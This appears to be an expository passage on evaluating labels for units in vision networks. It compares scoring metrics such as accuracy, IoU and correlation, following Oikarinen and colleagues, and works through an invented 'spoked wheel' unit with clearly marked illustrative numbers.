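A label such as "dog fur" is a prediction about which images will activate the unit, so researchers can score it. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of doing so. The most common is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. To show the weakness of this method, they describe a unit that responds only to pets and is tested on images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" fits every image that activates the unit, so it scores as highly as "pet". Measuring how many of the images that fit the label activate the unit gives "dog" a perfect score, even though the cat activates the unit too. Intersection over union (IoU) ranks "pet" first because it divides the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit by the number that do either.

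The problem is worse for units that rarely fire, because they are inactive on most images, as most labels would predict. For example, a unit might fire for only 100 of 10,000 images, exactly the ones that fit its correct label.

| Label | Images that fit it | Active images that fit it | Accuracy | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Too broad | 200 | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
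| Too narrow | 50 | 50% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly distinguishes the labels, while IoU and correlation penalise both mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores do this by removing half of a correct label's images at random, or by doubling the label's size with random wrong images. To pass each test, a score had to fall for nearly every unit. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both. Even correlation failed when half of the test images came from the top 0.2% of activations, a common shortcut.

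The checks also apply to experiments in which people choose which of two photographs activates a unit more. Oikarinen and colleagues consider Zimmermann and colleagues' version close to a measure called AUC, which barely changes when the label of a unit that rarely activates becomes too broad. People who learn from the examples only that a unit responds to animals may therefore do nearly as well as people who learn that it responds specifically to pets.

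Passing the checks is a minimum requirement. All these scores compare a label with activations, so none of them measures what Pohl and colleagues call functionality. They also depend on the test images, so they cannot separate "cow" from "grass" if the two always appear together in those images.

### One invented unit, tested step by step

Suppose that a search on a unit in a layer with a 13 × 13 grid produces a picture of a spoked wheel. Before running any tests, the researcher decides which results would count as a pass and writes down the hypothesis that the unit responds to spoked wheels of any colour within 30 pixels of the centre of its receptive field, that the rest of the channel does the same elsewhere in the image, and that the network uses the channel to recognise bicycles. The numbers below are invented, and each failure is a separate example.

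| Test | Measurement | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move shapes within the receptive field | Correlation between the responses to 40 shapes at the centre and 30 pixels away | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Move shapes across the image | Grid positions, out of 169, where a wheel beats the other 39 shapes | 161 | 90 |
| Repeat the search | Runs, out of 20, that end in a wheel | 19 | 12 |
| Predict activations on new photographs | IoU of "contains a wheel" and "activates the unit" | 0.62 | 0.14 |
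| Show near misses | Activation for spokes without a rim, relative to a whole wheel | 25% | 96% |
| Set the channel to zero | Accuracy on bicycles, normally 90% | 78% | 89.5% |

The test in the first row gives one point on the position-correlation function of Pospisil and colleagues, and Conv2-113 would fail it. A failure in the second row usually involves the border. Researchers can check this by replacing the padding with real surroundings.

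For the third row, the researcher uses random starts, a diversity term and at least two different regularisers, and compares the final pictures by their plain activation. In the failing case, the other eight runs end in lattice fences whose activation is only 5% lower. The unit therefore has a second peak that a single run would probably have missed. The new hypothesis, "wheels or lattice fences", needs new test images, because the researcher used the old ones in forming it.

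For the fourth row, the researcher takes 10,000 photographs that were not used to choose the label. The unit's activation passes a preset threshold for 200 of them, and people who have not seen the activations find wheels in 220. If 160 photographs are in both groups, the IoU is 160/(200 + 220 − 160) = 0.62. If only 50 are in both, the IoU is 50/370 = 0.14. The researcher also scores rival labels. If "round object" fits 600 photographs, and 170 of them are among the 200 that pass the threshold, its IoU is 170/630 = 0.27. "Wheel" is then the better description if its IoU is 0.62, but not if it is 0.14.

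In the last row, the researcher also sets other channels to zero, one at a time, for comparison. If removing a random channel typically lowers accuracy by half a point, a drop to 89.5% is no evidence that the network uses this channel for bicycles. A drop to 78% would be evidence, especially if accuracy also falls for carts but not for dogs.

Only the first two tests reliably detect position dependence. All 20 searches maximise the same unit, so their results can agree perfectly without revealing it. The photographs may show that some wheels don't activate the unit, but not that their position is the reason. Only the repeated searches show path dependence directly, because the other tests don't use a search. The photographs can still show what the search missed, since lattice fences would appear among the images that activate the unit but contain no wheel.

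Most of these tests can still agree on a wrong label. Suppose the unit responds to lines that radiate from a point, and the photographs contain 150 spoked wheels and 10 other things with radiating lines, such as spider webs and daisies. The unit fires for all 160. "Wheel" scores 150/160 = 0.94 and "radiating lines" scores 1, but a few labelling mistakes could hide the difference. Searches that use an image generator may add rims because the generator learned from photographs of wheels. The other results also fit "wheel". The strongest photographs show wheels, the preference holds when shapes move, and removing the channel makes the network worse at recognizing bicycles, since bicycle wheels have spokes.

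Near misses distinguish the two labels. On a test set of 50 whole wheels and 50 sets of spokes without rims, "wheel" scores 50/100 = 0.5, while "radiating lines" still scores 1. This works only if someone thinks of removing the rim, so the researcher should look for ideas in the images that the label gets wrong, which either activate the unit without fitting the label or fit the label without activating it. The researcher can then draw whatever the images in either group have in common as the next test. For curve detector 379, the researcher would start with the images outside both curve groups, which account for the other 45% of its output.
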